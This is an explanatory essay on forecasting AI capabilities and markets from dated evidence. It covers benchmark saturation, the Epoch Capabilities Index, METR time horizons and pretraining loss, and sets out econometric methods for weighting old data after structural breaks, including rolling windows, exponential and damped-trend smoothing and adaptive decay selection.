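# Forecasting AI capabilities and markets from dated evidence under structural change

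## Old evidence, level changes and structural changes

Forecasts of AI capabilities and markets use measurements of past models, prices and sales to estimate future ones. These measurements go out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months, new companies start selling them, and the tests change. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give a two-year-old number relative to one from last month. Most of the methods for deciding this come from econometricians, who build statistical methods for economic data. They worked on the same problem for decades before AI, mostly for inflation, output and exchange rates.

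### What forecasters try to predict

The most familiar capability measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right, so it can't exceed 100%, but a straight line fitted to rising scores eventually will. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Scores that flatten near the top of the scale therefore reflect the limits of the test more than any slowdown in the models.

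In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest level anyone has observed. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. By this index, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

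The "nearly half" figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions, though. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 94%, their index is 0.91, which is in their highest category. If all 10,000 questions are counted, the same gap is three standard errors wide and the index is near zero. When they switched to the full count as a check, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, with most of the others moving to a neighbouring one. The link with age is therefore more robust than the "nearly half" figure.

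One way round the ceiling is to combine many benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 raises its expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Models well above or below 145.4 all score near 100% or near zero, so the benchmarks barely separate models in those ranges. The scale is arbitrary because Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences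 between models are meaningful.

The time horizon has more natural units. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR developed the measure, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January 2026, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval is wide partly because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest.

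Pretraining loss comes from an earlier stage of a language model's development, when its developer trains it to predict text, before it learns to hold a conversation or write software on request. The loss measures how badly this base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens (words or fragments of words), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so "log-perplexity" is the same as the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the loss as a measure that developers could share, and published figures from OpenAI, where he is chief scientist.

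Models with similar loss can differ in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss is even harder to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently and use different data (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

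The usual market measures are annualised revenue, market share and price. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and for a fast-growing company it is well above revenue over the past year. A firm growing 10% a month with $100 million in revenue last month has annualised revenue of $1.2 billion, but its revenue over the last twelve months is about $750 million. Market share is one seller's fraction of a total. Shares sum to one, so a newcomer's gain reduces somebody else's share even if every seller is growing. The total may be revenue, tokens or users, and a cheap, heavily used model can lead in tokens while trailing in revenue. Price usually means dollars per million tokens. Anyone quoting a price trend has to say what is held fixed, since the price of the best model on sale can rise while the price of last year's level of capability falls.

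### The age of evidence

The age of evidence is the time between the date an observation describes and the date being forecast. If someone forecasts December 2027 using a December 2026 paper that reports tests run in June 2025, the evidence is two and a half years old, even though the paper came out only a year before the forecast date.

Gaps of this size are common. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models. The newest identifiable model in each had been out for a median of 474 days at publication. This median was 246 days in 2023 and 531 in 2026. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. Peer review explains only part of the delay. Where journals gave a date of receipt, the median age of the model was already 299 days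 when the manuscript arrived, and publication took a median of 137 more days. The median age in preprints was lower, at 218 days.

Some of the rise since 2023 was almost inevitable, because there were few old chatbots to test that year. Gabashvili's sources also changed, from existing reviews in the early years to fresh searches in 2026. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) calculates that the average lag between a model family's release and the study naming it would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026 if medical researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of model families. The actual lag was 6.08 quarters, so researchers did move to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the lag from growing.

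A careful reader could correct for this if papers said when the testing took place, but most do not. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found an explicit evaluation date in only 18.4% of the full-text papers it checked. In its typical example, a second-tier model tested in 2024 and cited in 2026 amounts to a 2023 product presented to people who have 2026 ones. Across 12,668 papers, the median tested model was 10.45 ECI points below the best model available at the time of testing. In the 746 papers that stated a date, the tested models were still behind, but by only 3.52 points. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from how Gringras and Salahshoor filled in missing dates, or researchers who report dates may also choose better models.

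An old result, such as GPT-4's score in 2023, still describes the model that was tested. Its age matters when somebody uses it as evidence about a different model or year, and how much it matters depends on what has changed in between.

### Stationary series and four kinds of change

A series is stationary if its average, its spread and the way neighbouring values relate to each other stay the same over time. For such a series, a ten-year-old observation is as good a guide to the average as yesterday's, so discarding it loses useful information. Capability and revenue series are not stationary, because they climb. Forecasters instead make the weaker assumption that some underlying quantity is stable, such as the yearly gain in ECI or the percentage growth in revenue. That assumption can fail in several ways, which need different remedies.

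The mildest failure is a level shift, in which the series moves up or down once and then behaves as before. For example, a developer might halve its price, after which the price keeps falling at the old rate. The old trend line is then too high by a constant factor of two, so a single correction fixes it.

A slope change is a change in the growth rate, so the error of the old trend grows with the forecast horizon. OpenAI's loss data seem to show one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two line segments to the data, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it. Extending the old line would overestimate the loss by about 0.134 after one year and 0.268 after two.

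A market-structure change is more fundamental because it alters which sellers or products exist, how buyers choose among them, or what counts as the market. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anybody can run it, and within a month thirty hosting companies might be selling what one company sold before. A forecaster can re-estimate the old growth rates, but she has no past observations of the thirty newcomers to estimate from.

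Finally, results can change because the method of measurement has changed. When METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models also made the trend since 2023 steeper. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was also revised. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version history at systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the June release, together 42% of the original 350. A series that combines scores from before and after that release may show a jump caused by the revision rather than by any change in the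 models.

Level changes and structural changes can be hard to tell apart from the numbers alone. The slope of OpenAI's loss curve appears to change, but Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but accepts that it is possible and that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

Econometricians call any abrupt and lasting change in a parameter a "structural break", even if only the average changed (a level shift). A paper that reports good forecasts under structural breaks may have dealt only with level shifts, in which case its success is no evidence that its method would work in a market that thirty new sellers have just entered. Below, "break" has this broad sense, and "market-structure change" means a change in who sells, what they sell or how buyers choose.

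### Errors, intervals and how much of the past to use

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Bias is the average error, so a forecaster who is always two points too low has a bias of two. Variance is how much her forecasts would scatter across different samples of data from the same world. Two common summaries of a set of errors are mean absolute error, which ignores the signs and averages the sizes, and mean squared forecast error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives large misses more weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same mean absolute error as four errors of 2, but their mean squared error is 7 rather than 4. Theoretical work often uses the squared measure because it equals the square of the bias, plus the variance of the forecast, plus the noise in the outcome that nobody could have predicted.

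Forecasts given as ranges are judged by coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. About ninety of a hundred 90% intervals should contain the outcome. Very wide intervals meet this standard easily, so width matters too. It also matters what an interval describes. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, a December 2025 model, an ECI of 155.07, with a range from 153.04 to 157.24. That range describes how precisely existing test results determine that model's score, so it can't serve as the margin of error for a forecast of the next model's score.

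Choosing the estimation window, the stretch of past data used to fit the forecast, involves a trade-off between bias and variance. OpenAI published losses for thirteen models. Fitting all of them includes the long, slow decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, which makes the fitted slope much less steep than the recent one. The resulting estimate is stable, but biased if the change is real. Fitting only the models since February 2026 removes that bias, but the slope then depends on a few points, and one odd measurement can change it substantially. Most of the methods in this field compromise between the two, and the best compromise depends on how large the change was, how long ago it happened and how noisy the data are.

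Forecasters usually use a backtest to find out which method would have done well. They pick a past date, fit the method only to data up to that date, forecast the later values and record the errors, then repeat the process with a later date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a similar design, fitting several candidate curves to capability data and comparing how well each predicts points left out of the fit.

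A backtest should use the data as they stood at the time, which is easy to get wrong with AI measures. Epoch fits the ECI to all models and benchmarks jointly, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's score may shift when new results come in, even if its own data have not changed. A backtest of a 2024 forecast that uses today's scores therefore includes information from the future. Using the original data would not fix the other weakness, which is that a backtest can only test a method on changes that the record contains. A method may handle every level shift and slope change of the past few years and still be untested on the entry of a new kind of seller.

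## Theory: when old observations improve a forecast

A backtest can show which method did well on one past record, but not why or how well it would do after a larger or more recent change. Those questions are easier to answer for a series simple enough to analyze exactly. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the next value of a series whose values scatter around a mean that is constant except for one shift.

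### A mean that shifts once

The forecaster has k observations from before the shift and m from after it, each with independent noise of variance σ². The shift changed the mean by δ, or d = δ/σ standard deviations of the noise. For now, we assume that she knows the date of the shift and that the mean does not change again before the next value arrives.

If she drops the old data and forecasts with the average of the m new observations, her forecast is unbiased. Its variance is σ²/m, and the next value adds its own noise, so the mean squared forecast error is:

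new data only: σ²(1 + 1/m)

If she averages everything, the variance falls to σ²/(k + m). But a fraction k/(k + m) of the observations come from the old mean, and they pull the average away from the new one by δk/(k + m). Adding the square of that bias gives:

all data: σ²(1 + 1/(k + m) + d²k²/(k + m)²)

Pooling is better when the second expression is smaller, which requires d²k²/(k + m)² to be less than 1/m − 1/(k + m). The right-hand side equals k/(m(k + m)), and multiplying both sides by (k + m)²/k² leaves:

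d² < 1/m + 1/k

The sum 1/m + 1/k is the variance of the difference between the new average and the old one, in units of σ². Pooling therefore improves the forecast whenever the true shift is smaller than one standard error of that difference, even if the forecaster is certain that the mean has moved.

A forecaster has k = 20 old observations and m = 5 new ones, with a shift of d = 1 between them and noise of σ = 1. Pooling helps only if d² is below 1/5 + 1/20 = 0.25. Here d² = 1, so she should not pool. Pooling gives an error of 1 + 0.04 + 0.64 = 1.68, against 1.20 for the new data alone. If the shift were half as large, both methods would give the same error, 1.20.

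She can also do something in between. If the old data get a total weight of w, the error is σ²(1 + d²w² + w²/k + (1 − w)²/m). This is lowest when w(d² + 1/k) = (1 − w)/m. Dividing w among the k old observations and 1 − w among the m new ones gives the best weight on each old observation, relative to a new one:

1/(1 + k·d²)

In the example the ratio is 1/21 and the error falls to about 1.17. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) derives the same weights in different notation. The result also implies that the k old observations together are worth k/(1 + k·d²) new ones, which is 0.95 in the example. That number stays below 1/d² however large k is, so a million old observations are worth less than one new one when the mean has moved by one standard deviation, but could be worth almost sixteen when it has moved by a quarter of a standard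 deviation.

The formula does not use an observation's age, so one from the day before the shift gets the same weight as one from ten years earlier, since both describe the old mean equally well. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already proposed a single weight for all observations in each period between breaks. They objected to estimation windows that count some pre-break observations fully and others not at all.

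How much the treatment of old data matters depends on the size of the shift. Pesaran and colleagues work out a case with 95 old observations and five new ones. For a shift of half a standard deviation, dropping the old data reduces the error by 2.9% relative to pooling, while the best possible window reduces it by 6.1% and the best weights by 9.9%. For a shift of two standard deviations, all three reduce it by about 74%. After a large shift, then, it is important to remove most of the old data, but the exact method hardly matters.

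An observation's age matters when the mean drifts a little every period instead of jumping once. Pesaran and colleagues show that the best weights then shrink by a constant factor γ for each period of age, as in exponential smoothing. The right γ depends on the ratio of the typical drift to the noise, which equals (1 − γ)/√γ. A γ of 0.95, which gives a half-life of 13.5 periods, is right only if the mean typically moves by about 5% of the noise's standard deviation each period. Someone who halves the weight of AI data every few months is implicitly assuming much faster drift, at least if the data are monthly.

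After several shifts, the best forecast may not give the newest observations the most weight. Suppose a forecaster has five observations from each of three periods. The mean of the first period was one standard deviation below today's, and the mean of the middle period was two standard deviations above it. The best weights put 19% more on each observation from the first period than on each current one, because the low early values cancel part of the error from the high middle ones. The forecaster can find these weights only if she knows the relative positions of all three means, which she rarely does.

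### Regressions and noisier data

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, extend the argument to regressions, where the forecast depends on other variables. They find that as the forecaster moves the start of her window further back before the break, the squared bias never falls, but the variance does if the old data were no noisier than the new. She should therefore use more old data when the break was small, when she has few new observations, or when the noise increased at the break.

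In the simple model, if the old observations have q² times the noise variance of the new ones, the best relative weight becomes 1/(q² + k·d²). Less noisy old data deserve more weight, but in total they still can't be worth more than 1/d² new observations, because even a perfectly measured old mean is wrong by δ. In the example with d = 1, k·d² is 20, so q² would have to be large to make much difference.

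Pesaran and Timmermann assume that the explanatory variables are unrelated to the errors at every date, past and future. They concede that this is often unrealistic, and it fails whenever a series is forecast from its own past values. When it fails, adding old data need not make the bias steadily worse. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated pairs of series that wander but stay tied to each other. In one experiment with ten observations after the break, the forecast error rose as he added the first five older observations, then fell, and was lowest with all 100 of them. Testing only a few older observations would therefore have wrongly suggested leaving them all out.

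### When the size and date are unknown

So far the forecaster has known the size of the shift, but in practice she has to estimate it from the same 25 observations. The difference between her two averages has a standard error of 0.5, so when the true shift is 1, about 95% of her estimates will lie between 0 and 2. With an estimate of 0 she would give old observations full weight, and with an estimate of 2 she would give them 1/81 of that weight.

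The table shows the resulting mean squared forecast errors for k = 20, m = 5 and σ = 1. The last column gives the error from using the estimated shift in the formula for the best weights, assuming normal noise with known variance and a known shift date.

| True shift d | Pool all data | Drop old data | Best weights, shift known | Same formula, shift estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
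| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.23 |

At d = 1, the best weights do 0.03 better than dropping the old data if the forecaster knows the shift, and 0.03 worse if she has to estimate it. Estimated weights are therefore mostly useful for keeping her from discarding good data when the shift was small or never happened. When the shift was large, they do slightly worse than dropping the old data.

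Forecasting is harder when the date of the break is unknown. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error*, calculate how large a break must be to be worth modelling. They measure its size by ζ, which in the simple model is d²/(1/m + 1/k). The square root of ζ is the size of the shift in standard errors. When the date is known, the critical value of ζ is 1, the same threshold as before. The best weight on the pooled forecast is 1/(1 + ζ), and the rest goes to the forecast from new data. In the worked example ζ is 4, so the pooled forecast has a weight of one fifth.

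The critical break size rises to as much as three standard errors when the forecaster also has to estimate the date of the break. Boot and Pick obtain this figure by simulating breaks too small to date exactly, even with a very long series. A forecaster who dates such a break too late discards good observations, which raises the variance. If she dates it too early, she includes some old observations, which adds bias but also lowers the variance, so this mistake often harms the forecast less.

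The critical size is largest for breaks near the start of the sample and falls steadily for more recent ones. Although an early break leaves plenty of new data, a search for its date has far more room to err on the late side and throw away good observations. The two-standard-error shift in the worked example would be too small to act on if it had come near the start of a long series and its date were unknown. If the forecaster knew the date, the shift would clearly be large enough. For economic series, Boot and Pick find that breaks worth modelling are much rarer than standard tests suggest.

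Pesaran and colleagues address the same problem by averaging the best weights over all possible break dates. A newer observation falls after the break for more of those dates, so it gets more weight. Even a forecaster who believes in a single abrupt shift therefore has reason to favour recent data, because she doesn't know which observations come from before the shift, and age is her best clue. They also find that knowing the date of the break is more useful than knowing its size. For AI data the date is sometimes public, as when a developer announces a price cut or an evaluator changes its test suite, and a forecaster should use it.

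### Trends

Most AI series climb or fall, so a forecaster usually has to estimate a slope as well as a level. Slopes need much longer windows. In EarthSoft's *trend regression calculations*, a help page for statistical software, the standard error of a fitted slope is the standard error of the residuals divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the dates from their average. For n points equally spaced at interval h, that sum is h²n(n² − 1)/12, so:

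variance of the slope = 12σ²/(h²n(n² − 1))

For observations taken at a fixed interval, the variance of the slope is inversely proportional to n(n² − 1), which is 990 for ten points and 120 for five. Halving the window from ten points to five therefore multiplies the variance of the slope by 8.25, whereas it only doubles the variance of an average. The time covered matters more than the number of points, so testing many more of this season's models is a poor substitute for a longer record. Extending a series of five monthly observations to ten months reduces the variance of the slope by 88%, while taking ten observations within the original four-month span reduces it by only 39%.

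However, using an old slope causes a bias that grows with the horizon. If the true slope has changed by Δ per month, a forecast twelve months ahead is off by 12Δ. The error from a badly estimated recent slope grows at the same rate, so if the forecaster knows the current level, a longer horizon makes both errors larger but doesn't change which slope is better. The old slope is better when Δ² is less than the variance of the recent slope estimate minus the variance of the old one.

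Suppose a forecaster has ten monthly observations before a slope change of Δ and five after it, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 1. The variances of the old and new slope estimates are 0.012 and 0.1, so the old slope is better as long as Δ is below about 0.30 a month. If Δ is 0.2, the old slope biases a twelve-month forecast by 2.4, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. Its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error, leaving out the noise in the outcome) is 2.7, compared with 3.8 for the unbiased new slope. A mixture with about two-thirds of the weight on the old slope would have a typical error of 2.2.

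### Why shifts in the mean do most of the damage

The results above cover how a forecaster should handle a break, but not which breaks she should worry about. Since the late 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued that shifts in a series' long-run mean cause most serious forecast failures, by which they mean errors much worse than the model's past performance would suggest.

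A model in which each value depends on the one before shows the reasoning. Let y be the series, μ its long-run mean, and ρ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the series returns to μ after a disturbance. The forecast for the next period is μ + ρ(y − μ). Now suppose the true values change to μ* and ρ*, and the forecaster keeps using the old ones. Once the series has settled around its new mean, her next error is:

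(1 − ρ)(μ* − μ) + (ρ* − ρ)(y − μ*) + noise

The second term averages zero because y is above μ* about as often as it is below, so a change in ρ makes her forecasts less precise but doesn't bias them. The first term always has the same sign, so a change in the mean does bias them. If the mean rises from 10 to 12 and ρ is 0.8, then until she changes the model, her forecasts for the next period will be too low by 0.4 on average, and her long-range forecasts by nearly 2.

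Clements and Hendry's taxonomy of forecast errors separates mistakes about the mean from mistakes about the dynamics (here, ρ), and divides each into changes in the true value, model misspecification and estimation error. It also includes errors in the latest data and unpredictable noise. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show that omitting a relevant variable does not bias forecasts as long as that variable's mean is stable, and that even a forecaster who had found the exact process behind her data would make systematic errors if its mean then shifted.

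Castle and colleagues take their evidence from Britain around the 2008 recession. From 2008 to mid-2011, a standard model overpredicted annual GDP growth by 1.1 percentage points on average, with a root mean squared error of 1.65. When they added the model's latest error to its next forecast, the average error almost disappeared and the root mean squared error fell to 0.98. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, includes this correction among the protections against shifts in the mean. Unemployment did not shift in the same way after the recession, and the same kind of correction raised the error of its forecasts from 0.90 to 1.10. Both results fit the theory, but they come from only two series in one country, and Castle and colleagues could see the shifts before they chose the examples.

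The argument is less general than it may sound because it assumes that the mean and the dynamics can change independently, and often they can't. Forecasters commonly write the same model as y = γ + ρ × (previous y) + noise, which makes the long-run mean γ/(1 − ρ). If γ stays at 5 and ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the mean falls from 50 to 25. A change in dynamics that looked harmless in the first version of the model therefore halves the mean in this one. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, revised the taxonomy to cover such cases. The defensible claim is that the damage to forecasts comes from whatever moves the mean, including many changes that don't look like mean shifts at first.

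Finding the shift does not guarantee a better forecast either. In the same 2024 paper, a model of British wage growth fitted to 1862–2009 had a root mean squared error of 1.89 percentage points over the following nine years. Adding the historical level shifts detected by a search improved the fit to the past but raised the forecast error to 3.36. Also letting the effect of past inflation change in the 1970s reduced the error only to 2.59. For models that forecast a series from its own last value, Castle, Doornik and Hendry explain why ignoring old shifts can be harmless. The ignored shifts push the estimate of ρ towards 1, and a model with ρ near 1 forecasts something close to the latest value, so its forecasts return only slowly to an outdated mean. That can't be why the simpler wage model did better, because it doesn't use past wage growth.

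The best ECI score to date is a series with no long-run mean. For such a series, where ρ equals 1, Castle, Doornik and Hendry note that γ becomes the growth rate. The shift that harms forecasts is then a change in slope. On this theory, a forecaster of capability trends should watch for changes in the growth rate before anything else.

All of these results assume that the old and new observations measure the same quantity, so that the shift between them has a definite size, and that no further break comes before the date she is forecasting. If a shift has only just happened, m is zero, so she has only the old data and her forecast is wrong by the full δ on average. A change in market structure can leave her with no observations at all, because k and m are both zero for a company that has yet to start selling.

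## Methods that give older data less weight

Forecasters seldom know the size and date of the last shift, so they can't calculate the best weights for old data. Many therefore reduce the weight of old data by a fixed rule instead of searching for a break, which Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010) describe as slow and imprecise in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*. Such a rule doesn't require a break date, but forecasters must choose how quickly the weights fall.

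### Rolling windows

With a rolling window, the forecaster adds the newest observation each month, drops the oldest, and averages the H that remain:

forecast = (sum of the last H observations) / H

The variance of this average is σ²/H. After a level shift, new observations gradually replace the old ones, and when m of them have arrived, the average still misses a fraction 1 − m/H of the shift. For a window of nine months, that fraction is 67% after three months and zero after nine.

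A moving average over the last H months gives each observation equal weight until it leaves the window, so the forecast can jump just because an odd value has dropped out. A more serious problem is that the average lags behind a steady trend. It describes the middle of the window, so the forecast for next month is behind by (H + 1)/2 months of growth, or five months for a nine-month window. Someone forecasting a rising series can average the monthly gains instead, or fit a line within the window.

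### Exponential weighting

Exponential weighting replaces the sudden cut-off with a gradual decline. Each observation gets γ times the weight of one that is a month newer, where γ, the decay, lies between 0 and 1:

estimate = Σ γᵃ × (observation of age a) / Σ γᵃ

If an observation's weight is multiplied by γ each month, its half-life in months is ln(0.5)/ln(γ). With γ = 0.8, the half-life is about 3.1 months, and a year-old observation has 7% of the weight of a new one.

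Comparing the variance of such an estimate with that of a plain average shows how much data it effectively uses. A weighted average with weights w has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². For a long series with γ = 0.8, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and their squares to 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78, so the variance is σ² × 2.78/25 = σ²/9. The estimate is as precise as a plain average of nine observations. In general, this effective sample size is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, note that the variance does not fall to zero however long the record becomes. With γ = 0.8, one year of monthly data is equivalent to 7.8 observations, and fifty years to nine.

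Simple exponential smoothing is the same method in a form that needs only the previous estimate:

new level = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × old level

Here α = 1 − γ, so a decay of 0.8 moves the estimate 20% of the way towards each new observation. Suppose a price has been $10 for years, then falls to $5 and stays there. The estimate is $9.00 after one month, $8.20 after two and $7.56 after three, when it has yet to reflect 51% (0.8³) of the drop.

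The nine-month window and the exponential estimate with a decay of 0.8 have the same variance, and both lag a steady trend by five months of growth. After a level shift, the exponential estimate is closer to the new level for the first seven months, and the window is closer after that. By the ninth month, the window contains no data from the old level, while the exponential estimate is still short of the new level by 13% of the shift.

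The formula also works for irregular dates, which are normal for AI data, as long as a is the actual age in months. But a month with many results can then dominate the estimate. Ten benchmark results from this month have a total weight of 10, while one result from each earlier month adds up to no more than 4, however far back the data go. If the ten results share a source of error, such as the same flawed test, the estimate is much less precise than its effective sample size suggests.

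### Trends and damped trends

Holt's method extends exponential smoothing to series that climb or fall. The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the slope as well as the level, and updates both each month:

level = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × (old level + old slope)

slope = β × (level − old level) + (1 − β) × old slope

forecast h months ahead = level + h × slope

The forecaster chooses two smoothing parameters, α for the level and β for the slope. After enough months on a steady trend, the forecasts stop lagging behind it. The method does badly after a level shift, because part of the jump enters the slope estimate, which the method multiplies by the forecast horizon.

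For example, suppose α = β = 0.2 and a series that has always been 100 jumps to 110 and stays there. The forecast for a year ahead rises each month until it peaks at about 124 in the seventh month after the jump. That is 14 above the new level, an error larger than the jump of 10. A developer's one-off price cut would have the same effect in the other direction.

The damped version of the method reduces this overshoot. The forecaster multiplies the old slope by φ, a number below 1, wherever it appears in the two updates, and assumes that growth keeps shrinking by the same factor in future:

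forecast h months ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × slope

In the same example with φ = 0.9, the year-ahead forecast reaches about 115. Hyndman writes in *Forecasting in R* that short-run forecasts have a trend and long-run forecasts are constant. The constant is level + slope × φ/(1 − φ). According to the textbook section *7.2 Trend methods*, forecasters usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because smaller values damp the trend very strongly and larger ones are hard to tell from no damping. With monthly data, the forecast levels off after adding the equivalent of 4 months of growth at today's rate if φ is 0.8, or 49 months if φ is 0.98.

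A damped trend assumes that growth will slow, which is a strong assumption to make about AI. Suppose a capability measure doubles every four months and a forecaster applies a damped trend to its logarithm, with φ = 0.9 per month. Her year-ahead forecast includes only 6.5 months of growth, so she predicts a threefold increase. If the doubling continues, the true increase is eightfold. Damping therefore helps with temporary spurts and level shifts, but it makes forecasts too low when growth is sustained or speeding up.

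### Averaging over many windows

A forecaster who can't decide which window of data to use can average forecasts from several windows. Pesaran and Pick start with a minimum window, lengthen it step by step until it covers the whole record, and give every forecast equal weight. The forecaster has to choose only the minimum window and the size of the step.

When each forecast is simply an average of past values, averaging the forecasts from windows of different lengths gives older data less weight. An observation appears in every window long enough to reach it, and in a window of i months it has a weight of 1/i. With 24 months of data and windows of 6 to 24 months, each of the newest six observations gets 7.9% of the total weight and the oldest gets 0.2%. The resulting estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 17 observations.

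Pesaran and Pick prove that after a single level shift, the average over windows has a smaller bias than the longest window alone. In the 24-month example, the average still misses 76% of the shift after three months, compared with 88% for the full record. Averaging can raise or lower the variance, so they don't get an equally general result for the squared error.

This method does worst after a large recent shift, because its longer windows still include old data. In the example, its estimate has yet to reflect 34% of the shift after nine months, compared with 13% for exponential weighting with a decay of 0.8. The slower adjustment is a reasonable trade for the extra precision if the forecaster suspects that any shifts were small.

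### Choosing the decay or window from the data

All of these methods require the forecaster to choose at least one number. *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change* (Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) uses past forecast errors to choose it. For each candidate decay, the forecaster goes back to an early month, forecasts the next value using only the data before it, and records the squared error. She repeats this for every later month and averages the squared errors. She then uses the decay with the lowest average. The forecaster can choose H for rolling windows in the same way.

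Giraitis and colleagues prove that in a long series this choice forecasts about as well as the best fixed decay. The proof covers steady levels, drifting levels, trends and, if it happened long enough ago, a single level shift. For a shift of size δ in independent noise with standard deviation σ, the procedure tends to settle on a rolling window of only post-shift data once the number of new observations exceeds:

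(σ/δ) × √(3T)

T is the length of the whole series. The switch is delayed because most of the errors in the average come from before the shift, when long windows forecast better. In one simulated series with a shift at observation 110, the formula predicts a switch at about observation 128, and the actual switch came at about 125. Just after the shift, the chosen window became longer than it would have been without the shift.

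A monthly series that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 now has about 48 observations. For a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives a wait of √144 = 12 months. The wait is six months for a shift twice as large and two years for one half as large. Developers replace their models faster than that. Giraitis and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by also using the data to choose where the evaluation period starts, but a shorter period leaves fewer errors to compare.

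Many AI series, such as OpenAI's thirteen published losses, are too short for the method. *Adaptive forecasting*, by Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios, describes software that implements it. By default, the software compares decays over the latest 50 observations. It uses fewer for shorter series, but needs at least 21 observations, or 31 with its default settings for modelling the remaining dependence between errors.

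Even when the software runs, a short series may not show which decay is best. If the level is constant, the expected squared error with decay γ is 2σ²/(1 + γ), which is 1.11σ² for a decay of 0.8 and 1.05σ² for 0.9. A forecaster with a dozen noisy errors can easily miss this difference of about 5%, or conclude that the worse decay is better.

A low decay value chosen by the procedure also doesn't prove that anything has changed. Giraitis and colleagues show that if the correlation between one month's noise and the next is high enough (above one third in the simplest model), discounting old data improves forecasts even when the level is constant, because the latest noise helps to predict the next. With a trending series, the procedure selects a very short memory. This reduces the lag but doesn't project the trend forward, so a forecaster of AI capabilities would do better to apply the procedure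 to monthly gains or to the errors of a trend model.

How fast to discount older data also depends on the forecast horizon. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (2016), which is about combining several forecasters' predictions, warns that discounting too fast may slightly improve short-term forecasts but make longer-term ones quite poor. Giraitis and colleagues choose the decay rate based on forecast errors one period ahead, so their method may discount older data too fast for forecasting next year.

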